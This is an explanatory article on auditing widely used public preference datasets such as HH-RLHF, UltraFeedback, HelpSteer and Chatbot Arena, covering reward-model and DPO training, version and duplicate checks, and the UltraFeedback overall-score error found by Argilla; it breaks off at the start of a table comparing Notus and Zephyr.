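# Audits of widely used public preference datasets

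## The datasets and how they were made

A public preference dataset is a released collection of judgements by people or AI models about which of two or more AI answers is better. Developers use these judgements to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to rank them. Open research often uses five sources: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, the HelpSteer series, Skywork's preference collection and the votes from the website Chatbot Arena. An audit is a re-examination of such a dataset after release, usually by people who did not make it.

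The basic unit is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, the better one labelled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of the answers and ratings used to make such a pair. A user asks when, by general consensus, to take vitamin D supplements. The open model Falcon-40B-Instruct replies in two sentences, suggesting the morning or afternoon and advising the user to consult a professional about dosage. Meta's LLaMA2-70B-Chat gives a four-point list on mornings, sun exposure, meals containing fat and keeping to a routine, followed by a warning about excess. OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the short reply 3 out of 5 for following the instruction, because it lacked detail, and the long one 5. On that criterion, LLaMA's answer becomes "chosen" and Falcon's "rejected". A reader who wanted a one-line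 answer might well prefer Falcon's, but the finished pair would not record that disagreement.

### What training does with a pair

A reward model turns pairs into scores. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe the usual design: a language model with one extra layer that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. The Bradley-Terry formula connects two rewards to a probability:

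P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of answers A and B. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards leaves these chances unchanged. Such rewards are therefore comparable only between answers to the same prompt, as *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out.

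Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss −log P(chosen beats rejected), summed over all pairs. If the model already scores the better answer two points higher, a correct label gives a loss of about 0.13 and barely changes the model. If the pair is mislabelled, meaning its label contradicts the criterion the raters had to apply, the loss is about 2.13 and training pushes the two rewards in the wrong direction about seven times as hard. A few wrong labels among easy pairs can therefore affect the model more than their number suggests. After training, the reward model scores new answers from another language model, and reinforcement learning moves that second model towards high-scoring answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

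*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shorter route, DPO, which trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from the model that RLHF would ideally produce. If π_ref is the model before preference training, that ideal model π* gives answer y to prompt x with probability

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

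The constant β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels when the two rewards go into the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss that contains only the language model's own probabilities:

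−log σ( β log[π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)] )

Here σ is the same S-shaped function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), y_c is the chosen answer, and y_r is the rejected one. DPO raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, measured against the starting model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a more direct use of the preference data. A faulty label therefore affects the language model directly, with no intermediate reward model to inspect.

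### Paid raters: HH-RLHF and HelpSteer

The AI company Anthropic built HH-RLHF ("HH" stands for "helpful" and "harmless") in 2022 from conversations between crowdworkers and its own models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the two separate tasks that produced the data. In the helpfulness task, a worker asked for help with any text-based matter, saw two answers at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. In the red-teaming task, a worker tried to provoke harmful output, such as help with a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* answer. Each conversation continued from the answer picked, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, while red-teaming conversations tended to get worse. To train a harmless model, a developer has to treat the answer that the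 red-teaming worker passed over as the better one.

Anthropic gave the workers no definition of harm. Bai and colleagues let them interpret it "as they see fit", hoping that varied data reflecting many people's judgments would be about as useful as a smaller, more closely checked set. They told workers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. From the roughly 20 workers who had by then supplied about 80% of the data, they kept those who wrote varied and sophisticated dialogues, without selecting for the quality of their labels. When the researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

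The comparisons came in three batches. The first, from Anthropic's earliest model, has 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. The second has 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 red-teaming comparisons. For the second batch, a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) chose the best of several candidate answers, usually 16, before a worker saw any. The last batch has 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, and no red-teaming, from models that Anthropic retrained roughly every week. Just over a quarter of the roughly 162,000 comparisons concern harm, and nearly all of these feature the weakest model. The two tasks also conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other, though a model trained on a mixture learned to handle both.

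Researchers at the chip company Nvidia worried that a choice between two answers does not record why one is better, so a model may learn to favour length over substance. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) therefore asked about 200 annotators in the United States to score each answer separately, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The dataset contains 37,120 scored answers, all from a single Nvidia model. It has no pairs, so users who need them have to binarize the scores, that is, turn them into a single chosen-versus-rejected label, for instance by comparing helpfulness.

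HelpSteer had one annotator per answer. For HelpSteer2, in 2024, Wang and colleagues used at least three, and added two more when the helpfulness scores were more than two points apart. About 1,000 people scored two answers to each of 10,681 prompts. More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users share their conversations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first round to 0.791 in the final data, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements most. Some of the gain came from clearer guidelines, and some came from discarding data, since Nvidia and its contractor Scale AI threw out about half of all annotations. The final figure therefore covers the answers on which people could agree, and is a weaker guide to how hard the task was.

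The same annotators had also compared the two answers directly, and Nvidia released those judgements later in 2024 as HelpSteer2-Preference. The scale ran from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. After Wang and colleagues removed outlying votes, strong disagreements and pairs that averaged out to zero, 7,118 pairs remained. Where two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. No binarization rule could recover these preferences from the scores. The format made only a modest difference in training. On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 prompts with a known better answer, a reward model that learned to predict helpfulness scores reached 93.0%, a plain Bradley-Terry model 91.5%, and the best combination of the two 94.1%.

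HelpSteer3-Preference, released in March 2025, keeps the −3 to +3 scale and covers a wider range of tasks. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for programming and fluency for the 13 languages other than English. Unlike the 7,118 training pairs of its predecessor, it includes comparisons that average out to a tie, so anyone who trains on it has to decide what to do with them.

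### Models as judges: UltraFeedback and Skywork

UltraFeedback replaced human ratings, which are slow and costly, with those of an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares answers. Cui and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, gathered 63,967 prompts from six existing collections, including ShareGPT and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. For each prompt, they randomly chose four models from a pool of 17, ranging from small open models to GPT-4, and collected 255,864 answers in total.

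GPT-4 then judged every answer twice. In one pass it saw all four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason. In a separate pass it saw one answer at a time, wrote a critique and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. An error was later found in these overall scores. Users can binarize UltraFeedback in at least two ways, by averaging the four aspect scores or by using the overall score, and the two methods may pick different winners. Cui and colleagues trained reward models both ways, mixing in other public data, and tested them against human preferences. Accuracy was 71.0% with the averaged scores and 69.9% with the overall scores. They suspect that GPT-4 scored more consistently when it saw the four answers together. The design assumes, as they state, that GPT-4 can imitate human annotators and judge fairly.

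Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, made its 2024 dataset by filtering and merging earlier ones, without collecting new judgements. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, began with about 378,000 pairs from seven public datasets and kept 81,973. Almost three quarters of these come from the Magpie series, in which a language model writes both the user's question and the answers. A reward model called ArmoRM picked the best and worst of five answers to form each Magpie pair. Liu and colleagues kept the highest-scoring pairs, favouring mathematics and code. They noticed that ArmoRM often rated a small model's answers above those of larger models, which they attributed to a bias in ArmoRM, so they subtracted a fixed amount from the scores of the weaker models' pairs. They report that this correction worked in practice, but they did not look for the best amount to subtract.

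The remaining pairs were judged in other ways, so the collection mixes at least four ideas of what "better" means. GPT-4 labelled about 8,500 pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset in which the rejected answers look polished but contain errors. Another 7,221 pairs from HelpSteer2 and 6,709 from the safety dataset WildGuardMix are based on human judgements. For the WildGuardMix pairs, Liu and colleagues applied a rule that prefers refusal if the prompt is harmful and compliance if it is benign.

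The list of seven sources doesn't show every earlier model and dataset that influenced the data. Wang and colleagues list ArmoRM among the reward models trained on GPT-4-generated data, so GPT-4 probably influenced Skywork's Magpie labels indirectly, through ArmoRM. HelpSteer2 includes longer conversations in which the assistant's earlier turns were written by an Nvidia model that had been trained partly on HH-RLHF.

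### Votes from the public: Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena started in 2023 as a doctoral research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes before learning their names. Each comparison is called a battle, and the site estimates a model's rating, called its Arena score, from all its battles. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describe the scores in *Chatbot Arena* as Bradley-Terry coefficients. The same formula is used to train reward models, but here it rates whole models instead of single answers. Here too, only the differences between scores are meaningful, so the operators have to choose a reference point. In 2025 they fixed the score of an older model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1,114 points and measured the other models relative to it.

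The research collective LMSYS ran the site at first. Its *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) made 33,000 conversations with votes public, when the site had collected about 53,000 votes. The release also included 3,000 judgements by experts, mostly graduate students, on a fixed set of questions. GPT-4 agreed with human judges on those questions more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other (LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*, an archived copy of the same announcement). This gives some support for using LLMs as judges, though it covers only six models from early 2023. In September 2024 the project moved to its own site, lmarena.ai (LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024), and became known as LMArena. It has been called Arena since January 2026.

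A larger release followed in 2025, with about 140,000 votes cast from 17 April to 25 July. Voters could choose either model, a tie or "both bad". From late May, visitors could continue a conversation after voting, and the site then drew two new models and gave both the winning answer as part of the conversation (LMArena, 2025). About 70% of votes are the first in their session. In the others, the models are partly continuing text that a different model wrote, and LMArena found that this shifted some scores. Including later votes lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

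### The datasets compared

| Dataset | Released | Size | Who judged | Scale of judgement | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | April 2022 | about 162,000 comparisons | crowdworkers | choice of one answer | training reward models and assistants |
| Chatbot Arena, first votes | July 2023 | 33,000 conversations | site visitors | vote between two models | ranking models, preference research |
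| UltraFeedback | October 2023 | 63,967 prompts, four answers each | GPT-4 | 1–5 on four aspects; 1–10 overall | training reward models and chat models |
| HelpSteer | November 2023 | 37,120 answers | about 200 annotators | 0–4 on five attributes | training models to predict and follow attributes |
| HelpSteer2 | June 2024 | 10,681 prompts, two answers each | about 1,000 annotators | 0–4 on five attributes | training reward models |
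| HelpSteer2-Preference | October 2024 | 7,118 pairs | 3–5 annotators per pair | −3 to +3 | training reward models |
| Skywork collection | October 2024 | 81,973 pairs | people, GPT-4 and ArmoRM | chosen or rejected | training reward models |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | March 2025 | 40,476 comparisons | over 6,400 annotators | −3 to +3 | training reward models |
| Arena, 140k votes | 2025 | about 140,000 votes | site visitors | either model, tie, both bad | ranking models, preference research |

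Some of these figures differ between copies of the same dataset. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, for example, lists 128,287 items for the last dataset in the table.

The Arena is the clearest case of continued use in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major lab uses the leaderboard and that its paid evaluation service has reached 100 million dollars in annualized revenue. Researchers also still use the original HelpSteer, although it is three years old and has two successors. *ORBIT* (2026), a study of how to steer a model's behaviour without retraining it, takes its questions from HelpSteer and compares its method with others that rely on the dataset's human ratings. Skywork AI has moved to a newer collection, SynPref-40M, which it used to train the reward models presented in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback are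 older, but they remain in use indirectly through models and datasets built with their help.

### What an audit can examine

An auditor would naturally start with the labels, either asking new raters to judge the same pairs or comparing a label with the scores behind it. How much an auditor can prove this way depends on what the makers asked annotators to do. HelpSteer's annotators had written guidelines for every score, so an auditor can call a rating wrong by the makers' own standard. HH-RLHF's workers had no such standard for harm, so anyone who relabels those pairs has to supply a definition, and a critic can reply that the original worker held a different one.

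The content of the prompts and answers matters as well as the labels. Red-teaming chats contain harmful text by design, and conversations that real users typed may contain personal details. Nvidia told its HelpSteer2 annotators to skip any sample with names, addresses or phone numbers, but this rule depends on annotators noticing those details and following the instruction. Tracing each prompt and answer to the dataset or model it came from is a separate task, which helps auditors find test questions in training data and flaws carried over from another dataset.

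Collection rules are the hardest part of a preference dataset for outsiders to check. They cover who may judge, which models take part, how often each model appears and which judgements the makers discard. A downloaded file includes the votes that were kept but seldom those that were discarded. The makers of HelpSteer2 published their filtering steps, but an auditor of a live leaderboard may need the operator's records or have to infer the rules from patterns in the votes.

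## Identifying the version and what it covers

Before testing any labels, an auditor has to establish which rows are in the file, because one dataset name can refer to several collections. Researchers using the name HH-RLHF, for example, have trained on anywhere from about 70,000 to 160,000 comparisons.

### One name, several datasets

Anthropic's own copy is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) counts 169,352 rows in that copy, about 161,000 for training and 8,550 for testing. The training rows alone roughly match the 162,000 comparisons that Anthropic described in 2022. Some papers probably include the test rows and others don't, which would explain why *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset as 170,000 dialogues, while *Multi-Objective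 Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) gives approximately 160,000.

A paper may quote the size of a full dataset but use only part of it in its experiments. Lee and colleagues left out the harmlessness data because the goals of helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and took their comparisons only from the "base" subset, which is Anthropic's first batch. They used only the chosen answers from the "online" subset, the last batch, as examples for the model to imitate.

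Some researchers treat the first batch (44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons) as the whole dataset. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) uses a helpful set and a harmless set, each with over 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, which fits the first batch. It randomly splits each test set, using two thirds for validation and one third for the final test. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) drops every sample longer than 512 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), which leaves 34,873 helpful and 35,908 harmless training examples. If it also started from the first batch, the length limit removed about a fifth of the helpful examples and about a seventh of the harmless ones.

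Two other totals are harder to explain. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) lists 115,396 pairs. Dong and colleagues removed low-quality samples, conversations with empty turns and incorrect labels, but this deleted only about 10% of the data across all their sources, which can't by itself explain a drop from 161,000. Anthropic's three batches contain 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, so they may have left out the red-teaming data, although their description doesn't mention this. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) audits a training set of 76,256 pairs. A footnote links to rm-static, a derived dataset that another Hugging Face user posted, which may be the source of the smaller set.

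| Source | Size | Likely contents | Share from red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obi and colleagues | 169,352 rows | all batches, training and test | about a quarter |
| Dong and colleagues | 115,396 pairs | possibly helpfulness only | possibly none |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | over 80,000 training examples | first batch | about half |
| *Elephant in the Room* | 76,256 training pairs | possibly a derived copy | unclear |
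| *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* | 70,781 training examples | first batch, shorter samples | 51% |

The last column matters most to an auditor. An error rate measured on a copy that is half red-teaming data is weak evidence about a copy with none, even if both papers call their data HH-RLHF. Results for "helpful and harmless" training may also come from more than one dataset. Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took harmlessness data from Anthropic and helpfulness data from a separate collection of Reddit comments. Other variants are deliberate, such as those in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), which compares the full dataset with a helpful-only version and one without prompts that contain certain identity terms. The paper warns that this last version is not an improvement.

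The direction of the red-teaming labels also needs checking. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* describes the selected answer as the more harmful one, while *RLAIF vs. RLHF* describes the preferred answer as the safer one. Reversing labels that already favor the safer answer will train a model to prefer the more harmful answer. Reading a few dozen red-teaming pairs should show which answer the labels favor in a particular copy.

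### Counting rows and finding duplicates

The first step is to record the account that posted the file, the dataset's name, the subset, the split and the exact revision. Hugging Face keeps a history of changes, so a name without a revision can refer to different contents on different days. A checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, lets others confirm that they have the same file.

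The next step is to count the data and state what was counted. Obi and colleagues classified 338,704 HH-RLHF texts, exactly twice the number of rows, because they treated the chosen and rejected conversations separately. Dong and colleagues made 340,025 pairs from UltraFeedback's about 64,000 prompts, because four answers to one prompt allow six comparisons, and they kept all except ties and those their filters removed. Their count for the original HelpSteer is 37,131 pairs, which is close to its 37,120 scored answers even though pairs and answers are different units.

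Removing duplicates requires a similar decision about units. To find exact duplicates, an auditor can standardize spacing and capitalization, then look for identical text. Near duplicates need a looser test, such as n-gram overlap, which looks for shared runs of n consecutive words. Either test can compare prompts alone or prompts together with both answers. Including the answers is safer for preference data, because two rows with the same prompt and different answers record two separate judgements. The comparison should also ignore the order of the answers. Otherwise it will miss rows that contain the same answers with opposite labels, and these contradictions are among the most useful things a duplicate check can find. The same pass can pick out pairs with an empty answer or two identical ones, both of which *Elephant in the Room* found in HH-RLHF.

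In HH-RLHF, workers compared answers at every turn, so two rows can come from successive turns of one conversation and share most of their text. A check for identical prompts will treat them as different. Dong and colleagues' copy has 115,396 pairs and 115,092 distinct prompts, so few prompts repeat exactly, but these counts don't show how many prompts are longer versions of others.

This affects the check for overlap between training and test rows. If a developer splits the data row by row, a model may train on the fourth turn of a conversation and be tested on the third. UltraFeedback has the same problem when each prompt produces up to six pairs. Developers can avoid it by grouping rows by opening message or prompt and putting each whole group in either the training set or the test set. An auditor who receives a finished split can search for opening messages that appear in both sets and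 report test accuracy with and without the rows that contain them.

### Tracing a merged collection

Merged datasets should record the source of every row, but many don't. TuluDPO, a widely used collection of 272,898 pairs, combines more than seven earlier datasets, including UltraFeedback. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out that TuluDPO has no information about individual samples, which makes detailed analysis difficult. They compared it with UltraFeedback, a HelpSteer dataset, the code collection Code-Preference-Pairs, and ORPO, a mixture of 44,218 pairs. They drew on all five to build a new mixture, UltraMix.

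TuluDPO and UltraFeedback overlap substantially, so Djuhera and colleagues removed repeated prompts. The two collections often had different answers to the same prompt, but the researchers judged the differences mostly minor and stylistic. Removing the repeats is a reasonable way to stop some prompts from counting twice in training. In an audit, it would discard evidence, because auditors look for pairs of near-identical answers with conflicting labels.

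Deduplication can also obscure where rows came from. Djuhera and colleagues describe the final 190,000-row UltraMix as a 170,000-row version plus 20,000 additions. But according to their percentages, the rows credited to UltraFeedback fell from about 25,500 to 8,400 between the two versions, while those credited to TuluDPO rose by about 38,500. Additions alone can't produce these changes. One possible explanation is that prompts found in both datasets were credited to TuluDPO instead of UltraFeedback in the later version. In any case, the 4.4% of UltraMix labelled as UltraFeedback is a minimum, because more UltraFeedback data may have arrived through TuluDPO.

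The "HelpSteer" in this comparison is HelpSteer2, according to a note in the appendix. Djuhera and colleagues turned its ratings into pairs by comparing mean scores, so their results apply to those pairs, not to the preferences that Nvidia's annotators gave directly.

An auditor should trace the origins of the tools as well as the data. Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels with a reward model called FsfairX, which agreed with only 70–80% of them in every collection except the code one. FsfairX's training data included UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, although they call the model independent. Its agreement with UltraFeedback's labels therefore partly measures how well it learned them. They also tried Skywork's reward model on TuluDPO and ORPO and found broadly similar score differences, which eases the concern somewhat, though not for UltraFeedback itself.

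### What the prompts ask for

Once auditors know which rows a dataset contains, they can check what those rows cover. Djuhera and colleagues had the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct assign each prompt to one of 12 task categories and rate its difficulty and quality on five-point scales. The table shows the results for the four general collections, excluding the category "others".

| Task | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback | TuluDPO | ORPO |
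|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 50.8% | 49.1% | 38.3% | 37.6% |
| Mathematics | 3.3% | 3.6% | 16.7% | 28.9% |
| Coding and debugging | 5.2% | 13.4% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| Reasoning | 3.4% | 9.8% | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| Creative writing | 8.6% | 6.3% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Advice seeking | 6.8% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Planning | 6.0% | 3.4% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Brainstorming | 5.4% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
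| Role playing | 5.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Editing | 2.8% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Data analysis | 1.7% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

Elsewhere, the same paper lists TuluDPO as 48.6% information seeking and only 5.3% mathematics. The figures above come from its full breakdown, which matches its main discussion. Still, the conflict is a reason to recompute the shares from the annotations that Djuhera and colleagues released.

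Percentages also don't show how much the datasets differ in size. ORPO has the highest share of mathematics, but this is about 12,800 pairs, compared with 45,600 in TuluDPO and only about 350 in HelpSteer2. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the number of examples may matter more than the share, since models trained on TuluDPO did better at mathematics. Their results support this only in part. Both of the main models they trained scored higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, when trained on TuluDPO, but higher on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, when trained on ORPO.

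The quality ratings are more open to dispute. Llama rated over 75% of prompts in UltraFeedback, TuluDPO and ORPO as good or excellent, but 35% of those in HelpSteer2 as average or worse. Many of the low-rated prompts lacked context or left the user's intention unclear. However, HelpSteer2's prompts come mostly from ShareGPT, and real users often write vague requests. Dropping the low-rated prompts may give developers cleaner training signals, but it would also remove some of the data most relevant to training a model that copes with ordinary users.

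Most of the collections are 96–99% English. TuluDPO is the exception, with about 12% in other languages, mainly French and German. Djuhera and colleagues didn't use language to select data for UltraMix because earlier work had found no significant link between language and performance after training. That may hold for the mostly English tests they used, but it is weak evidence about how well a model would work for someone writing in Hindi or Swahili.

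Chatbot Arena needs separate treatment because its prompts come from whoever visits the site. An auditor can run a language detector and a topic classifier over the released conversations, but the results describe people who chose to visit and vote, not chatbot users in general. Frequent visitors and repeated prompts also count for more. Datasets derived from the Arena can cover an even narrower range of prompts. The test that Dong and colleagues call Chat-Arena-Hard uses 500 prompts from live Arena data to measure qualities such as domain knowledge, problem-solving and technical accuracy, so it would be a poor guide to casual conversation.

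### What Value Imprint measured

Obi and colleagues classified HH-RLHF by the human values it expresses instead of by task. They searched nine journals in philosophy, ethics and the social study of science, selected 120 articles and grouped the values discussed in them into seven categories. Five researchers at Purdue University then labelled 6,501 HH-RLHF examples by hand. All five labelled the same 200 examples, and their agreement on these had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

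| Value | Share of hand-labelled examples |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

The researchers used these labels to train RoBERTa, a small language model suited to classification, and ran it on the whole dataset. People checked 500 of its classifications and found 84% correct. The model classified 33.8% of the chosen texts under wisdom and knowledge, 31.7% under information seeking and 1.8% under justice and rights.

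Information seeking and wisdom are the two largest categories, but the hand labels and the classifier rank them in opposite order. This isn't surprising, because the two are hard to tell apart. A question about where to get a flu vaccine counted as information seeking, and one about which military branch has the most personnel counted as wisdom. The two categories together make up about two thirds of the data by either method, so their combined share is more reliable than their ranking. The share for justice and rights is less stable, since the classifier's figure is little more than half the hand-labelled one.

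Obi and colleagues conclude that prosocial and civic values are underrepresented, and worry that models trained on such data may handle situations involving these values poorly. The shares alone don't establish this. They found almost the same distribution of values in the chosen and rejected texts, with justice and rights at 1.76% in both. This suggests the classifier mainly measured what the conversations were about, not which values the labels reward. A dataset could contain few conversations about rights, all of them labeled well.

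The classifier may also have missed many of the answers. It read at most 128 tokens of each text, while Dong and colleagues found that prompts in their copy of HH-RLHF average 160 tokens. The two models split text into tokens differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But if the classifier read from the start, as is usual, it often stopped before the answer, which is the only part that differs between the chosen and rejected texts.

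### What topic labels can miss

Both studies gave each text a single label, although many conversations involve several topics or values. Obi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the dominant value is subjective. They also describe their categories as mainly Western and unsuitable for code or mathematics.

Task labels describe the kind of request but not its subject. UltraFeedback's question about vitamin D supplements could be labeled information seeking or advice seeking, and neither label would show that it concerns health. A dataset in which half the requests are labeled information seeking might contain many medical questions or almost none. An auditor who needs to know whether a dataset covers medicine, law or elections has to add subject labels.

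Small categories are the least reliable. If the labelling model mistook 3% of UltraFeedback's information-seeking prompts for role playing, that would add about 1.5 percentage points to role playing, enough to account for its entire reported share. A random sample of 500 UltraFeedback prompts would contain only seven or eight labelled as role playing, too few to estimate how often that label is wrong. Human reviewers can instead check a fixed number of examples from every category and look for missed cases in the large ones.

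## The UltraFeedback scoring error and how it was found

Auditors usually need new judgements to test a dataset's labels, but some wrong labels contradict other information in the same file. For about 2,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, the top-scoring answer was one that GPT-4 had harshly criticized.

### Reading the top scores

Argilla, a company that makes data annotation software, found the error in November 2023 while developing distilabel, a tool for working with AI feedback. Its staff opened UltraFeedback in their own software and sorted it by the score of the chosen answer, highest first. Many of the answers at the top, which should have been the best, were useless.

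These were GPT-4's overall scores, each with a written critique. When Argilla's staff displayed the critiques next to the scores, they found highly negative critiques beside very high scores, usually 10. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, they soon identified hundreds of such examples. They reported the bug to UltraFeedback's makers and to the H4 team at Hugging Face, which had used the overall scores to train the chat model Zephyr.

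The Argilla developer dvsrepo (2023) described the pattern on the code-sharing site GitHub, in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*. Answers that had earned the lowest scores, 1 or less, had ended up with 10, 8.0 or 7.5. The developer checked a few hundred answers with a score of 10, and most were "totally useless" according to the critiques. One prompt told the model to act as a customer service chatbot for the bank Wells Fargo, and GPT-4 criticized the model for providing no output.

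### Searching with a sentiment filter

To find the remaining cases, dvsrepo proposed an automatic filter to flag high scores with negative critiques. It would run GPT-4's critique of the highest-scoring answer to each prompt through a sentiment classifier, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. A second developer, plaguss, built the filter with a small classifier trained on film reviews, which rated each critique from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

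About 1,800 answers had an overall score of 10 and a sentiment rating below 0.3, and plaguss judged that most of them needed correcting. The filter was less useful for answers with scores from 8 to just under 10. Those with extremely negative critiques, rated below 0.001, were imperfect but mostly acceptable.

The filter also missed obvious cases. It gave the Wells Fargo critique 0.99, almost the most positive score possible, but gave 0.0002 to a similar critique of another answer that had ignored its instructions. This may be partly because GPT-4 was prompted to act as a teacher and offer constructive feedback, so even a damning critique could end with encouragement. GPT-4 ended the Wells Fargo critique by assuring the model that it's okay to admit to being unsure. The 1,800 cases therefore probably include some false alarms and leave out some real errors. Argilla's own estimate was about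 2,000.

As a further check, plaguss calculated how closely scores and sentiment moved together in groups with progressively higher scores.

| Score threshold | Answers | Correlation of score with sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62,670 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 61,895 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 58,044 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 42,703 | −0.05 |
| 9 | 9,964 | −0.60 |

Answers with higher scores should get more positive critiques, and in the larger groups they do, but among the 9,964 top answers the relationship reverses. A narrower range of scores tends to weaken a correlation, but it wouldn't normally produce a strong negative one. Sorting by score worked so well because the 1,800 suspect answers make up 18% of this top group, compared with about 3% of all prompts. An auditor who read 100 random prompts would expect to see about three of them and might dismiss them as noise.

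The search covered only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. If a very low score became 7.5 but another answer to the same prompt had an 8, the filter missed the false score. The 2,000 figure therefore estimates how many prompts had the wrong winner, and the number of wrong scores may be higher.

Comparing the overall scores with GPT-4's four aspect ratings would have been a simpler check. An answer with an overall score of 10 and aspect ratings of 1 or 2 out of 5 is suspect, whatever the tone of its critique. A 10 for a model that usually does badly is also worth checking. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated each model's average aspect rating in UltraFeedback, which ranged from 4.50 for GPT-4 to 2.57 for Falcon-40B-Instruct.

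### A possible cause

Argilla did not identify the cause in its posts. GPT-4 wrote its overall score as the last line of a text, so a program had to extract the number. A mistake in that extraction would explain how a sensible critique was paired with an absurd score.

The program may have treated any score of 1 or less as a fraction and multiplied it by ten, which would turn a 1 into 10, a 0.8 into 8.0 and a 0.75 into 7.5. This is only a guess from the pattern of false values, but it fits all three that dvsrepo listed. If it is right, dividing the affected scores by ten, as the developer suggested, would correct them.

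### What Argilla's new labels changed

Without waiting for a repair, Argilla stopped using the overall scores and binarized the dataset again, choosing the answer with the highest average across the four aspect ratings. This changed the chosen answer for about half of the prompts.

The scoring error can explain only a small part of these changes. It affected 2,000 of UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts (about 3%), while about half of the dataset, or 32,000 prompts, changed. Even if the new labels corrected every faulty prompt, those corrections would be roughly one in 16 of the changes. The other 30,000 or so came from replacing one kind of score with another.

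Half is a large share, given that GPT-4 produced both sets of scores. Two methods that each picked one of the four answers at random would disagree 75% of the time. But many answers were almost equally good, so the changes don't mean that half of the old labels were wrong. For the question about vitamin D, GPT-4 gave two of the four answers a 5 for following the instruction. Djuhera and colleagues note that it often gave identical scores to the chosen and rejected answers. When the top two answers are that close, a small difference between the scoring methods, or the rule for breaking ties, can decide which one becomes "chosen".

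### Notus against Zephyr

Argilla used the new labels to train a model called Notus. Notus started from the same partly trained model as Zephyr and followed the same DPO recipe, so only the preference data differed. The first two tests below use GPT-4 as the judge, and the others have reference answers.

| Test | What it measures | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|---|
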